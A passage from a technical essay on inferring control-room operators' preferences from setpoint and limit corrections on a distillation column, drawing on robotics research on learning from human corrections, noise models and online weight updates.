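The right-hand column is the grounding function, which the engineer already has as the calculation that solves the controller's problem again with and without the operator's value. For limits, this function maps many options to the same result. High limits of 19, 20 and 23 all leave the steam at 18, so at current conditions they have no value to any operator, whatever w is. This is the choice-model version of the binding test. The engineer learns no more about w from correction 4 in the sample record, the slack limit of 20, than if the operator had left the controller alone. If the operator set the limit with tomorrow's feed in mind, the engineer has to calculate its value under the conditions the operator expected. Jeon and colleagues allow for this by letting an option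 lead to different outcomes, each with its own probability.

Of the kinds of feedback that Jeon and colleagues cover, the proxy reward is the closest to a changed setpoint or limit. A designer writes down an objective for a robot after checking how the robot behaves in a few test environments. They treat this objective as a choice from all those the designer could have written, and judge it only by the behaviour it produced in those environments, so it may be wrong elsewhere. A high limit of 17 t/h should be interpreted the same way. It kept the column from flooding at a feed of 95 t/h, but the operator may not have considered whether 17 would also be right at 80 or 100.

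Operators also choose which kind of correction to make. An operator who clamps the steam when a high limit would have been enough may want the flow steady as well as low, which fits the comment "Column unsteady" on correction 3. Jeon and colleagues tested whether a learner benefits from considering this choice, using a grid world where a simulated person can either correct a robot's path or switch the robot off. If every available correction leads through lava, switching the robot off is a strong sign that lava is bad. A learner that considered the unused corrections ruled out more candidate objectives than one that didn't. But when the simulated person picked the kind of feedback at random, the same reasoning gave the learner badly wrong beliefs. Jeon and colleagues conclude that it is safer not to treat the choice as informative when people choose poorly between kinds of feedback. On a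 plant, some operators may clamp because they learned to do it that way, and where engineers have locked the limits, a nudge may be the only correction available.

### Changing the problem instead of the action

An operator who tightens a limit changes the problem the controller is solving, and the controller then computes a new action, whereas a person who pushes a robot arm changes its action directly. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) replay the same robot motion while a person rearranges the objects around it until the motion is acceptable. If the person moves a laptop out from under the arm, the motion is the same as before, so it cannot explain why the person now accepts it.

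Ngui and colleagues test this on a table with a laptop and a cup side by side, where the robot has to avoid only the laptop. None of their models could identify the laptop as the object that mattered from corrections that moved the arm, but one learned a good approximation of the rule from corrections that moved the laptop. They produced all the corrections themselves and leave a study of how people choose between the two kinds of correction to future work.

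The parallel with limits is loose, because Ngui and colleagues change the surroundings and keep the action, while a tightened limit does the opposite. On the column, the nearest equivalent to their edits is a cut in the feed. Suppose the operator leaves the steam at 18 but asks the upstream unit to cut the feed from 90 to 85 t/h, and the pressure drop falls from 252 to 246 mbar. This is not a correction in the sense used here, because the controller's targets and limits stay the same. But the pressure drop can explain the request, and an extra weight on steam cannot, because the steam flow did not change. Feed changes that operators requested therefore belong in the record next to the corrections.

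### Silence as evidence

If a correction is a choice, so is leaving the controller alone. In the two-option example, an operator leaves the setpoint at 18 with probability 0.27 if w = 2 and 0.95 if w = 0. The absence of a correction therefore favours w = 0 over w = 2 by about 3.5 to 1.

The assumed effort affects silence and corrections in opposite ways:

| Effort (units/h) | P(nudge) if w = 2 | P(nudge) if w = 0 | A nudge favours w = 2 by | Silence favours w = 0 by |
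|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 to 1 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.047 | 15 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.018 | 28 to 1 | 2.0 to 1 |

When a correction is harder to make, an engineer can infer more from an operator making it and less from its absence.

This all assumes the operator looked at the column and decided to leave it alone. Suppose the operator looks only one time in five. The probability of silence becomes 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.85 for w = 2 and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.99 for w = 0, and the ratio shrinks from 3.5 to 1.16. The ratio for a nudge stays at 15, because inattention makes a nudge five times rarer under both objectives. Corrections are therefore still good evidence when operators are busy, but silence provides almost none.

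Operators can also stay silent after a correction. In correction 6, shift C lowered the high limit to 17 t/h at a feed of 80 t/h, and the limit is still in place. Removing it would gain 1 unit an hour for an operator with w = 0 and lose 1 for an operator with w = 2. These are the figures for the nudge with the objectives swapped, so each time an operator looks at the limit and leaves it alone, that favours w = 2 by 3.5 to 1. If nobody is looking, the limit's survival is very weak evidence. An engineer who ignores this may mistake a stale limit for a strong preference because it has lasted.

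### When people step in

Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, criticise earlier methods for learning mainly from the moments when a person takes over and making little use of the rest. They model the decision to take over explicitly. A person supervises a robot and can take control at any time, but has to decide before seeing the robot's next action. The person therefore compares the action they would take with what they expect from the robot:

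P(intervene) = Φ(value of own action − expected value of the robot's action − c).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and c is the effort. When the expected improvement equals the effort, the probability is 0.5. With c = 0.5 on the column, this formula gives 0.69 for w = 2 and 0.067 for w = 0. The ratio is about 10, compared with 15 for the Boltzmann model. The choice between the two formulas matters much less here than the choice of β did.

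Korkmaz and Bıyık checked the model in a small test with ten people and one task, supervising a robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. The participants intervened about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The model predicted their interventions better than a rule that always predicts no intervention, and better than a neural network trained on the data from earlier rounds. Korkmaz and Bıyık also tuned the effort c for each task, with values from 3 to 150, so it does not measure how much effort anybody made.

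They name two further limitations that matter on a plant. The model assumes that the person accurately predicts what the robot will do. Suppose an operator agrees with the controller that 18 t/h is best but wrongly expects it to overshoot to 19.5. The operator expects a high limit of 18 to gain 2.25 units an hour, and sets it. The limit fails the binding test, and the log doesn't show why it was set. The model also uses only the current state, so it doesn't account for people who watch a problem develop and wait for a good moment to act.

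### What the timing adds

Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested whether the timing of a correction helps reveal its purpose. They used data from 120 people who each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it put blocks of different shapes into holes of matching colours. Some of the robot's planned motions were deliberately wrong. The participants believed that the robot was learning from them and that its successes would earn them a bonus, but it followed a fixed plan and everyone received the full bonus. The data cover 7,435 attempts and 3,585 corrections.

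The model had to infer where the person wanted the block to go. One version used only the place where the person grasped the arm and the direction of the first movement, a second used only the timing, and a third combined them. For corrections in the first 70, 80 or 90 per cent of the planned motion, the combined version did better than either of the others. When Wang and colleagues included the last tenth, the combined version did worse than the one using position and direction alone. This may be partly because they had set the balance between timing and position using corrections from the first 80 per cent.

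Wang and colleagues also tried to infer the goal more precisely from where the person let go of the arm. Timing brought no improvement over position at any stage, because people usually let go very close to the hole and timing could add little. Similarly, a setpoint of 17 t/h in a plant's log fully records the steam flow the operator wanted, but not why they wanted it. Timing could still help to infer the reason.

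Their study also found that a model predicting corrections from seven features of the robot's motion, such as its direction and its distance from the goal, did better than one using a single Boltzmann feature, which measured only how short the robot's path was. This is evidence against the idea that people judge a robot by efficiency alone, but weaker evidence about whether the Boltzmann formula works when value includes more than path length. In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, the team had found that people intervened sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent. That finding is hard to reconcile with any model in which people step in only when they expect a clear gain.

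Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, reused these data, keeping the 876 corrections from the first 90 per cent of the motion. Each correction yields two kinds of comparison. The person's path after the correction should be better than the one the robot had planned, and each moment of the robot's behaviour leading up to the correction should be worse, in the person's judgement, than the last. Wang and Fitzgerald trained models of the person's values on one or both kinds of comparison, then used them to infer the goal and to forecast how soon the person would step in.

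The model inferred the goal best from comparisons from after the correction, as long as it compared the two paths point by point. In the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose between designs, its mismatch with the true goal was 0.073 with these comparisons and 0.159 with comparisons from before the correction, where zero is perfect. Forecasting was more accurate with the comparisons from before the correction, with an average error of 0.94 seconds instead of 1.18. A model that used both kinds did about as well on each task as the better kind alone, and it still performed well on people whose corrections it had not seen in training. It also outperformed a version of Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, though Wang and Fitzgerald had to rebuild that model to estimate values instead of actions.

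In both studies, the experimenters knew which hole each block belonged in, so they could train their models on the right answers and check the results. A plant engineer can't do this, because nobody has a list of the true reasons for an operator's corrections. Wang and Fitzgerald also leave open whether a robot that used the learned values would need fewer corrections.

Comparing the moments before a correction does work for the column. Suppose the feed climbs from 80 to 90 t/h over a morning while the steam stays at 18, and the operator nudges the setpoint only at the end. If the operator grew steadily less happy with the column, something that changed must be the cause. The steam flow did not change, and an operator with an extra weight on steam would have gained as much from the nudge at the start of the morning as at the end. The feed did change, and the pressure drop rose with it from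 240 to 252 mbar. From the log entry alone, one would infer a preference for less steam, but given its timing, the operator was more likely responding to the pressure drop.

### How a plant differs from a robot arm

In the experiment that both studies used, each participant watched one robot and had an hour to complete 64 attempts, so each attempt lasted less than a minute. A control-room operator looks after many controllers and may wait an hour to see the result of a change. The three differences below are inferred from the column, without field data on operators.

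In a slow process, a correction can come before the trouble it is meant to prevent. An experienced operator who sees the feed pass 85 t/h and keep climbing may lower the steam at once, at a pressure drop of 246 mbar, because the column would otherwise be flooding by the time it settled. An engineer who took 246 mbar as the highest pressure drop the operator would accept would be 4 mbar too low. The operator then has to wait for the change to take effect, so an hour without another correction does not yet mean approval.

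Alarms also affect when corrections happen. If an alarm sounds at 245 mbar, corrections will cluster just after that point, and their timing will mostly reflect where an engineer set the alarm. An alarm also makes the absence of a correction easier to interpret. An operator who acknowledges the alarm and doesn't change the steam has almost certainly looked at the column, so the ratio for not correcting is closer to 3.5 than to 1.16. The record of corrections should therefore include alarms and acknowledgements, even when no correction followed.

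Divided attention makes it hard to tell how many decisions a quiet period contains. If an engineer counts every minute as a decision and assumes the operator looks one time in five, a quiet hour favours w = 0 by 1.16 to the power of 60, or more than 7,000 to 1. But the operator may have spent that hour on a pump at the other end of the plant. It is safer to count a decision only where the log shows that someone was attending to the column, such as by acknowledging an alarm or changing another setting on the unit.

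## Separating a signal from noise

The choice model uses a single number, β, to account for all of an operator's mistakes. On a plant, mistakes have more specific causes, and several leave a recognisable trace in the log. An engineer who looks for these traces first is less likely to interpret noise as a preference.

### Traces in the log

People tend to round the numbers they type, so steam limits cluster at 17 and 17.5 t/h, and hardly anyone enters 17.3. A rounded entry therefore stands for a range. At a feed of 90 t/h, an operator who works in half-tonne steps and wants to stay within 250 mbar will enter 17.5, although 17.75 would also meet that limit. An engineer who takes the entry literally will put the operator's limit at 248 mbar. When operators round down in half-tonne steps, this estimate can be almost 4 mbar too low.

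An operator who mistypes a setpoint often enters an odd value and quickly fixes it. Someone who means 17.5 and enters 15.7 will probably notice when the steam falls, and if they fix it before the column settles, the two entries count as one correction anyway. A slip that produces a plausible value, such as 17 for 17.9, is harder to catch, because the only sign of it is that it doesn't happen again in similar conditions.

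Corrections also have side effects. Cutting steam changes the column's temperatures and purities as well as its pressure drop, and the operator may have cared about only one of them. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, found that people pushing a robot arm also tended to change aspects of its motion that they had not meant to correct. On the column, the process gains determine the side effects. Every cut of 0.5 t/h lowers the pressure drop by 4 mbar, whether or not anyone was watching, so a fall in pressure drop after each correction is no evidence that the operator wanted one. It is more informative if the pressure drop was high before the corrections and low when operators left the steam alone.

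### Chasing random variation

Over-adjustment is harder to recognise because each move looks reasonable. Suppose the feed is 80 t/h and an operator wants to hold the pressure drop at 240 mbar. The readings fluctuate at random, and after each one the operator moves the steam setpoint just enough to cancel the deviation, using a ratio of 8 mbar per t/h of steam.

| Reading | Random deviation (mbar) | Steam setpoint (t/h) | Pressure drop (mbar) | Operator's next move (t/h) |
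|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +4 | 18.0 | 244 | −0.5 |
| 2 | +4 | 17.5 | 240 | 0 |
| 3 | −4 | 17.5 | 232 | +1.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 18.5 | 244 | −0.5 |

If the operator had left the steam at 18, the readings would have been 244, 244, 236 and 240, with a mean squared deviation of 12. The adjustments raised it to 24.

According to the Deming Institute, the quality-control writer W. Edwards Deming devised a funnel experiment to show the harm done by changing a process without first studying why it varies. He called this tampering. In the experiment, someone drops marbles through a funnel, aiming at a target on a sheet of paper. Quality America's *Tampering Effects and Diagnosis* lists his rules for moving the funnel between drops. Under the first, the funnel stays over the target. Under the second, if a marble stops at distance z from the target, the person moves the funnel by −z from its last position.

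The doubling follows from the second rule. Let eₖ be the random part of drop k, with variance σ². After that drop the funnel sits at −eₖ, so the next marble lands at

zₖ₊₁ = eₖ₊₁ − eₖ.

If successive random parts are independent, cancelling each deviation in full gives a variance of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so the typical miss is 41 per cent larger than with a fixed funnel. Cancelling only half of each deviation still adds a third to the variance.

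The moves also follow a distinctive pattern. Each is opposite to the last deviation, and however many there are, they add up to −eₙ, the latest random part with its sign reversed. Successive moves have a correlation of −0.5. A preference for less steam would instead lower the setpoint and keep it down. From moves that follow the first pattern, we can't infer how much the operator values steam, but we can infer which measurement they are watching and roughly where they want it.

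Another of Deming's rules is to place the funnel over the spot where the last marble stopped. Reshef, in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement*, notes that the results then get further and further from the target. A plant would have the same problem if each incoming shift set the steam flow setpoint to whatever flow it found. The log would show a slow drift that an engineer could mistake for a change in what operators want.

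Chemical engineers have reason to be wary of the analogy, though. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, accepts that active control can increase variance but argues that the conditions for this are uncommon in the continuous process industries, where such control has worked well for decades. Whether correction helps depends largely on how long disturbances last. If successive deviations have variance σ² and correlation r when nobody intervenes, cancelling the last one in full gives a variance of 2(1 − r)σ². This improves on doing nothing only when r is above 0.5, as it would be during a cold spell that affects the column all night.

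An operator working on top of an automatic controller may still be closer to Deming's funnel than MacGregor's argument implies, because a good controller has already removed the predictable part of the disturbance. An engineer can check this by calculating r from periods when the controller was running and nobody touched it. The many demonstrations of over-adjustment come mostly from classrooms. In the Deming Institute's *Impact of Process Tampering on Variation (Experiment)*, volunteers firing a catapult got the most scatter when they made whatever adjustments they thought necessary, and much less once they had fixed how they held and launched it. SPC for Excel's *Variation and the Funnel Experiment* describes plant operators who increased variation by over-controlling, but this is one anecdote from a software vendor.

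### Direction, agreement and prediction

Once the obvious noise is out of the way, the simplest test is whether operators move a variable in the same direction in similar conditions. Suppose the log contains 12 steam nudges at feeds close to 90 t/h, of which 10 are downward. If up and down were equally likely, the probability of a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would be

2 × (66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 = 0.039.

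The numbers in the bracket count the ways to get 10, 11 or 12 downward nudges out of 12, and 4,096 is the number of possible sequences. This sign test ignores the size of each nudge, so rounding hardly affects it. Over-adjustment would tend to produce a more even split than 10 to 2.

The engineer should choose the range of feeds before looking at the directions of the setpoint changes, since a range picked afterwards can make almost any pattern look significant. If an operator lowers the steam at high feed and restores it in the evening, counting both moves would cancel out a real preference. The engineer should instead record the upward move as the end of the correction.

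The test also assumes 12 independent decisions. If two people made all the nudges and each tends to repeat what they did before, the log contains much less information than that. A standard formula for the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the number of nudges, m the number per person and ρ the correlation between nudges by the same person. With six nudges each, a correlation of 0.5 reduces 12 nudges to the equivalent of 3.4, and a correlation of 1 reduces them to 2. In the worst case, one operator made all 10 downward nudges and the other made both upward ones, which amounts to one opinion against one.

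A cautious remedy is to give each person one vote, for the direction they chose most often. Two people who agree then give a p-value of 0.5, and the three shifts on the invented column could give no lower than 0.25. At least six people, all agreeing, are needed to get below 0.05. Many units don't have six independent sources of opinion, particularly if operators trained together or copy values from the same handover notes. Agreement can also come from a shared habit.

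A more demanding test is to fit a model to some of the corrections and check whether it predicts the rest. It is best to hold out whole people or whole weeks, because with randomly chosen entries held out, a model can score well just by recognising an operator who always types 17. The model should also beat two simple rules, one that predicts no correction and one that predicts each operator's previous value.

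Accuracy is a poor score for this. If operators intervene in one hour out of 200, a model that never predicts a correction is right 99.5 per cent of the time. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, faced the same difficulty when they recorded eight people supervising simulated robot arms that were learning three handling tasks. They compared ways of predicting when a person would take over:

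| Prediction rule | Share of predicted takeovers that happened | Share of actual takeovers predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at people's average rate | 8% | 8% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11% | 45% |
| The robot's recent progress has stalled | 18% | 61% |

Even the best rule was wrong about four times out of five when it predicted a takeover. The scores may be slightly too high, because Teegavarapu and colleagues say they used held-out data for both tuning and testing. An engineer is unlikely to predict the timing of a correction well. It is more realistic to predict its direction and size, given that someone made one.

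### An estimate of β for each correction

These tests work on groups of corrections, but Bobu and colleagues developed a way to judge a single one. Their robot carries a cup and has a short list of features a person might care about, such as the cup's distance from the table. Learning methods usually fix β in advance, so the robot looks for the best explanation on its list even if all of them are bad. Bobu and colleagues instead estimate β for each correction.

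They compare the person's push, u, with the gentlest push, u\*, that would have changed the listed features by the same amount:

β = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²)).

Here k is the number of dimensions in which the person can push and λ is the weight on effort. Someone who pushes the robot's arm straight down to bring the cup closer to the table wastes little effort, so β is high. If the push is mostly sideways and the cup only happens to get lower, β is low, and the person probably wanted something that isn't on the robot's list of features. The robot converts β into a probability that the listed features explain the push. It learned this conversion from earlier trials in which the experimenters told people what to correct. The robot changes its objective less when this probability is lower, and doesn't change it at all when the probability is zero.

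In a study with 12 people, the method worked about as well as a fixed β when participants corrected a feature on the robot's list. When they corrected a feature that was missing from the list, the robot ended up closer to the motion they had been asked to teach than it did with a fixed β, and they reported less unwanted learning. They did not rate the robot as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted. The method limited the damage from a correction the robot couldn't interpret, but it could not supply the missing feature.

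The formula doesn't carry over directly to the column, where the operator enters one number and has no way to push sideways. A similar calculation uses the loss to the operator in place of the wasted effort. If a correction costs the operator d units an hour more than their best option would under the assumed objective, the maximum-likelihood estimate from that correction alone is

β = 1 / (2d).

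This holds for the quadratic objective used here when the operator can choose any setpoint. It is only approximate when setpoints move in half-tonne steps, and an estimate from a single correction is very uncertain in either case, so it is better for ranking corrections than for measuring anything.

The table applies this to the five binding corrections in the sample record. The first explanation is that the operator puts an extra weight of w = 2 on steam, the value that fits the five steam flows best and makes 17 t/h the ideal. The second is that the operator puts no extra weight on steam, stays within 250 mbar and works in half-tonne steps. A dash means the correction was already the best option, so the estimate has no upper limit.

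| No. | Feed (t/h) | Steam after correction (t/h) | Excess loss if w = 2 | β if w = 2 | Excess loss with a 250 mbar limit | β with a 250 mbar limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 17.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 95 | 17 | 0 | – | 0 | – |
| 3 | 100 | 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 90 | 17.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0 | – |
| 6 | 80 | 17 | 0 | – | 1 | 0.5 |

An engineer who considered only the weight on steam would find correction 3 the least reasonable and might delete it as noise. The remaining flows would all lie between 17 and 17.5, and the fit would look better. But correction 3 came at the highest feed, and it most clearly shows that the operators were responding to something other than steam. Once the pressure drop is included, the model accounts for correction 3 without noise, but correction 6 now looks odd.

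A low β can therefore mean either a careless operator or a missing variable. Careless corrections should be scattered across conditions, whereas a missing variable tends to produce a cluster of unexplained corrections, for example at high feed, in hot weather or on one grade of product. The engineer should look for what the corrections in a cluster have in common and ask the operators about them. Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot might dismiss a correction it cannot explain and carry on with its task, but an engineer reading a plant log weeks later has time to investigate.

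A high β can also mislead. In another of their experiments, 12 people guided the arm to keep a cup of coffee away from their bodies, a goal that was not on the robot's list. Some of their paths also happened to avoid a laptop, and avoiding the laptop was on the list. From one of those paths, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person was trying to avoid the laptop. Correction 6 may be a similar case, since w = 2 explains it perfectly.

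The opposite error occurred when people were asked to keep the cup close to the table. The mathematically best path dropped to the table at once, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so they looked like poor judges of a feature that the robot did know about. All 12 demonstrations together still indicated the right objective. More data also helps with a missing variable, if the data are varied. Some explanation on the list nearly always fits a single correction, but there may be no one explanation that fits corrections made at several different feeds.

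### When the model of the operator is wrong

Estimating β corrects for the amount of noise in operators' choices, but not for systematic deviations from their best option. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. When a learner wrongly assumed the Boltzmann model to infer what each person wanted, it could do worse than if it had ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial beliefs.

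In one example, a person in a grid heads for a small reward nearby because they don't look far enough ahead to see a larger one. A Boltzmann learner estimates that the person values the small reward almost as much as the large one. On a real column, a steam cut might relieve the pressure drop within minutes and spoil the product hours later. An operator who judges the change by its first hour will cut steam too far, and the engineer will overestimate the operator's preference for less steam.

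Chan and colleagues also found that in many cases a learner that knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. Some biases made behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour would have been, provided the learner modelled them correctly. This happened because the simulated people acted differently under different objectives where rational people would have acted the same. Since the people were simulated, the results show how much a bias could matter, but not which biases operators have.

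Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, show that small errors in the model of a person can also be disastrous in principle. For any set of observed continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose objective the learner gets badly wrong. The construction is contrived, since it changes the person's behaviour at precisely the actions the learner observed.

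They then prove a more encouraging result for choice models that are strongly log-concave. Roughly, this means that once an increase in some weight has made an action less likely, a further increase cannot make it more likely again. The expected squared error in the weights is then at most

(2 / c) × D.

D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the person's real choice probabilities differ from the model's, and c measures how sharply the probabilities respond to the weights.

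The column's objective satisfies the condition with c = β/2 if the operator can choose any setpoint. Suppose β = 2 and operators round down, setting the flow an average of 0.25 t/h below their ideal. The ideal flow is 18 − w/2, so an engineer who ignores the rounding will overestimate w by 0.5, a squared error of 0.25. The divergence is 0.125 and c is 1, so the bound is also 0.25. The error in w is proportional to the average rounding, so halving one would halve the other.

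Hong and colleagues also tested the idea on ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash. The error in the inferred objective fell steadily as the researchers moved their model of the players from near-perfect play towards the players' actual behaviour. This is compatible with what Chan and colleagues found, because a large bias can still cause a large error. The bound also assumes that the right objective is among the candidates, so refining the choice model won't reveal a pressure drop that the engineer has left out.

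### How much weight a correction deserves

An experienced person's deliberate correction may not be better than what it replaced. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked this for their simulated robots by estimating how long the task would take after each human action, relative to the best possible action from the same position. The average ratio was 3.16 for interventions and 1.91 for demonstrations, in which people performed the task from the start. In 30 per cent of the intervention segments, the robot ended up further from finishing. Depending on the participant, the human's action was better than the robot's in 52 to 70 per cent of corrections.

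Some of the study's findings may not apply to plants. The participants steered a robot by hand with a 3D mouse, which is harder than typing a setpoint, and they took over when the robot was in difficulty. The study compared their actions with those of a controller trained on the same task, which sometimes did it differently. More importantly, the robot tasks had a clear measure of success, whereas the obvious measure on a plant is the controller's own objective, and by that measure even corrections that prevented flooding are mistakes. The study is a good reason not to copy corrections blindly, but an engineer can't use the same calculation to decide which ones were bad.

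Consistency is easier to measure. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, trained robots whose movements came from a large pretrained model, with a person correcting them when necessary. From these corrections they learned how the person would typically change a proposed movement, and how much that change varied in each dimension of the movement. The robot then had to keep the following quantity small:

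ρ = (1/D) Σ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ².

Here D is the number of dimensions, aᵢ is the robot's action in dimension i, hᵢ is the action the person is expected to choose, and σᵢ is the spread of the person's corrections. The robot has to stay close to the person's expected action where corrections are consistent and has more freedom where they vary. On a phone-charging task, the spread differed about threefold between the arm's joints, so a deviation in the most consistent joint counted about nine times as much as the same deviation in the least consistent one.

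The robots succeeded in an average of 91 per cent of trials across four tasks, compared with 58 per cent for the best of the main alternatives given the same amount of data. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the separate spreads with a single overall limit, the robots did as well at phone charging but far worse at hanging up a snack packet. The robots did even worse on the packet task when the model of the corrections left out the robot's proposed movement. This supports recording each correction in a plant log together with the action the controller would have taken, because otherwise variation in the controller's plans looks like inconsistency in the operator.

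An engineer can weight corrections to different variables in the same way, by the inverse of their variance, but must compare corrections made under similar conditions. The steam flows after the five binding corrections range from 16 to 17.5 t/h because the feed differed, and the two at a feed of 90 t/h are identical. With so few corrections in each condition, the estimated spread is unreliable, and Zhao and colleagues report the same weakness where their corrections were sparse. They leave multiple operators to future work. A single operator who always types 17 would have a spread of zero and receive unlimited weight, so the engineer should set a minimum spread and calculate the spread across operators as well as within each operator's entries.

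## Estimating objective weights from setpoint nudges

The calculations so far have compared a few candidate values of the extra weight on steam, such as 0 and 2. A real objective may have several unknown weights, each of which could take any value, so listing every combination soon becomes impractical. A robot also has to compute an answer while the person is still pushing it. Losey and colleagues therefore derived a rule that changes the weights a little after each correction. The rule takes one subtraction and one multiplication, so an engineer can easily apply it to setpoint nudges, but some of its approximations cause problems on a plant.

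### From a correction to a new weight

Their robot knows which features of a movement might matter to a person, such as the cup's height above the table, but not how much each one matters. It values a path ξ at

w · Φ(ξ),

where Φ(ξ) lists the path's total for each feature and w lists the weights. Ideally, the robot would keep track of the probability of every possible set of weights, but that takes too long on a moving arm. Losey and colleagues instead keep a single best guess, plan as though it were right, and revise it after each push.

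The robot first infers the path the person intended. A push acts at one moment, but the person presumably wants to change more of the path than that single point. The robot therefore spreads the push over the neighbouring points, smoothly bending its planned path ξᵣ into an intended path ξₕ with the same start and end.

It then needs the probability of that intended path. The Boltzmann model compares it with every other path the person could have wanted, and adding all of those up is too slow. Losey and colleagues approximate the sum by letting the robot's own path stand in for the alternatives:

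P(ξₕ | ξᵣ, w) ≈ exp(w · Φ(ξₕ) − w · Φ(ξᵣ) − λ‖ξₕ − ξᵣ‖²).

The last term is the penalty for effort. They combine this with a prior that makes large changes to the weights unlikely, a normal distribution centred on the initial weights w₀ with variance α. After taking logarithms and dropping everything that doesn't depend on w, the quantity to maximise is

w · (Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)) − ‖w − w₀‖² / (2α).

Setting its derivative to zero gives

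w = w₀ + α(Φ(ξₕ) − Φ(ξᵣ)).

Each later correction adds another term of the same form, so the new weights equal the old ones plus α times the difference in features between the corrected and the original behaviour. For example, if the person's path keeps the cup closer to the table, the weight on closeness to the table goes up.

### Nudging the column

Suppose the operator wants 17 t/h of steam, which corresponds to w = 2 in the objective (u − 18)² + wu. The controller starts with w = 0. Steam is a cost, so its weight should rise when the operator chooses less of it than the controller did:

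new w = old w + α(controller's steam − operator's steam).

With a weight of w, the controller chooses a steam flow of 18 − w/2. Suppose it recalculates its own target after each nudge, as the robot replans its path, and the operator responds by entering 17 again. The table shows the weight after each nudge and the steam flow the controller then chooses.

| Nudges so far | α = 1: weight, steam (t/h) | α = 3: weight, steam (t/h) | α = 4: weight, steam (t/h) |
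|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 18 | 0, 18 | 0, 18 |
| 1 | 1, 17.5 | 3, 16.5 | 4, 16 |
| 2 | 1.5, 17.25 | 1.5, 17.25 | 0, 18 |
| 3 | 1.75, 17.13 | 2.25, 16.88 | 4, 16 |
| 4 | 1.88, 17.06 | 1.88, 17.06 | 0, 18 |

With α = 1, each nudge halves the remaining error and the weight settles at 2. With α = 3, the controller overshoots but still settles. With α = 4, it alternates between 16 and 18 indefinitely.

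In that last case, the operator enters 17 every time, which shows that the operator wants the same thing throughout and that the learner is causing the moves. The moves alternate between a tonne down and a tonne up, so they would split evenly in a sign test and look much like those of someone chasing random variation. From the moves alone, an engineer could easily dismiss them as noise.

Mehta, Meng and colleagues (2023), in *StROL*, describe the same problem in a robot arm that keeps switching between avoiding a pitcher and approaching it because the person pushes too hard. They derive a general condition for a correction to bring the estimate closer to the true weights:

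α²‖g‖² − 2α(e · g) < 0.

Here e is the error in the weights before the correction and g is the difference in features. On the column g = e/2, so α has to be below 4. If the operator moves the setpoint twice as far as they want, the limit drops to 2. The limit also depends on the controller's own objective. If the penalty for leaving 18 t/h were only 0.25(u − 18)², the steam flow would respond four times as strongly to any change in weight, and α would have to be below 1. A value of α that works on one controller may therefore be unstable on another.

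Mehta and colleagues deal with this by training a neural network to adjust the rule, using simulated people whose corrections are noisy and biased. The adjusted rule estimated weights more accurately than existing rules in simulations and a user study, but it works best when the designer can specify what people are likely to want and how they tend to err. An engineer working through old logs doesn't need to learn quickly and can choose a smaller α.

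A small α requires more nudges, however, and operators may not make them. Suppose α = 1 and a nudge takes effort equivalent to 0.5 units an hour, as before. Once the controller has reached 17.5, moving it to 17 would gain only 0.25, so an operator who compared the gain with the effort exactly would leave it alone. The estimate would then stay at 1, half the true weight, because the rule updates it only after a correction.

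### Using the rule on a log

A person correcting a learning robot responds to its latest weights. In a plant log, earlier nudges haven't changed the controller's weights, so it returns to 18 t/h each time. With α = 1, 12 separate nudges from 18 to 17 would raise the weight to 12, and a controller with that weight would run at 12 t/h, its lowest permitted flow.

The approximate probability causes this problem. Any increase in w makes 17 t/h look better compared with 18, so the approximate probability keeps rising with w, and only the prior limits the estimate. The full Boltzmann model doesn't have this fault, because an operator with a weight of 12 would probably have chosen a setpoint far below 17 t/h.

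The engineer can avoid this problem in two ways. One is to compare each nudge with what the controller would have done under the latest estimate of w, rather than with what it did at the time. The differences then shrink from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25 t/h, as they did in the table, and after 12 nudges the estimated weight is almost exactly 2. The other way is to use the full Boltzmann model, which is easy to calculate when the only choice is a steam flow. With β = 2, a prior variance of 1 and 12 independent nudges to 17, the best estimate is 1.85, with a standard deviation of 0.28.

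The second method is better for a log because it measures uncertainty. Ngui and colleagues note that later robotics work also added uncertainty about the weights, which the original rule leaves out.

### Learning one feature at a time

Someone who pushes a cup closer to the table may tilt it by accident. The rule above would then change the weights on both height and tilt, and the person would have to undo the change to the tilt weight. Losey and colleagues call this kind of update all-at-once learning.

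Their alternative assumes that each correction is about a single feature. Ideally, the robot would work out how changing each weight alone would change its path, then pick the weight whose effect best matches the correction. That is too slow during a movement, so the robot picks the feature that the correction changed the most and updates only that feature's weight. This requires the features to be on comparable scales. The person can still correct a different feature with the next push.

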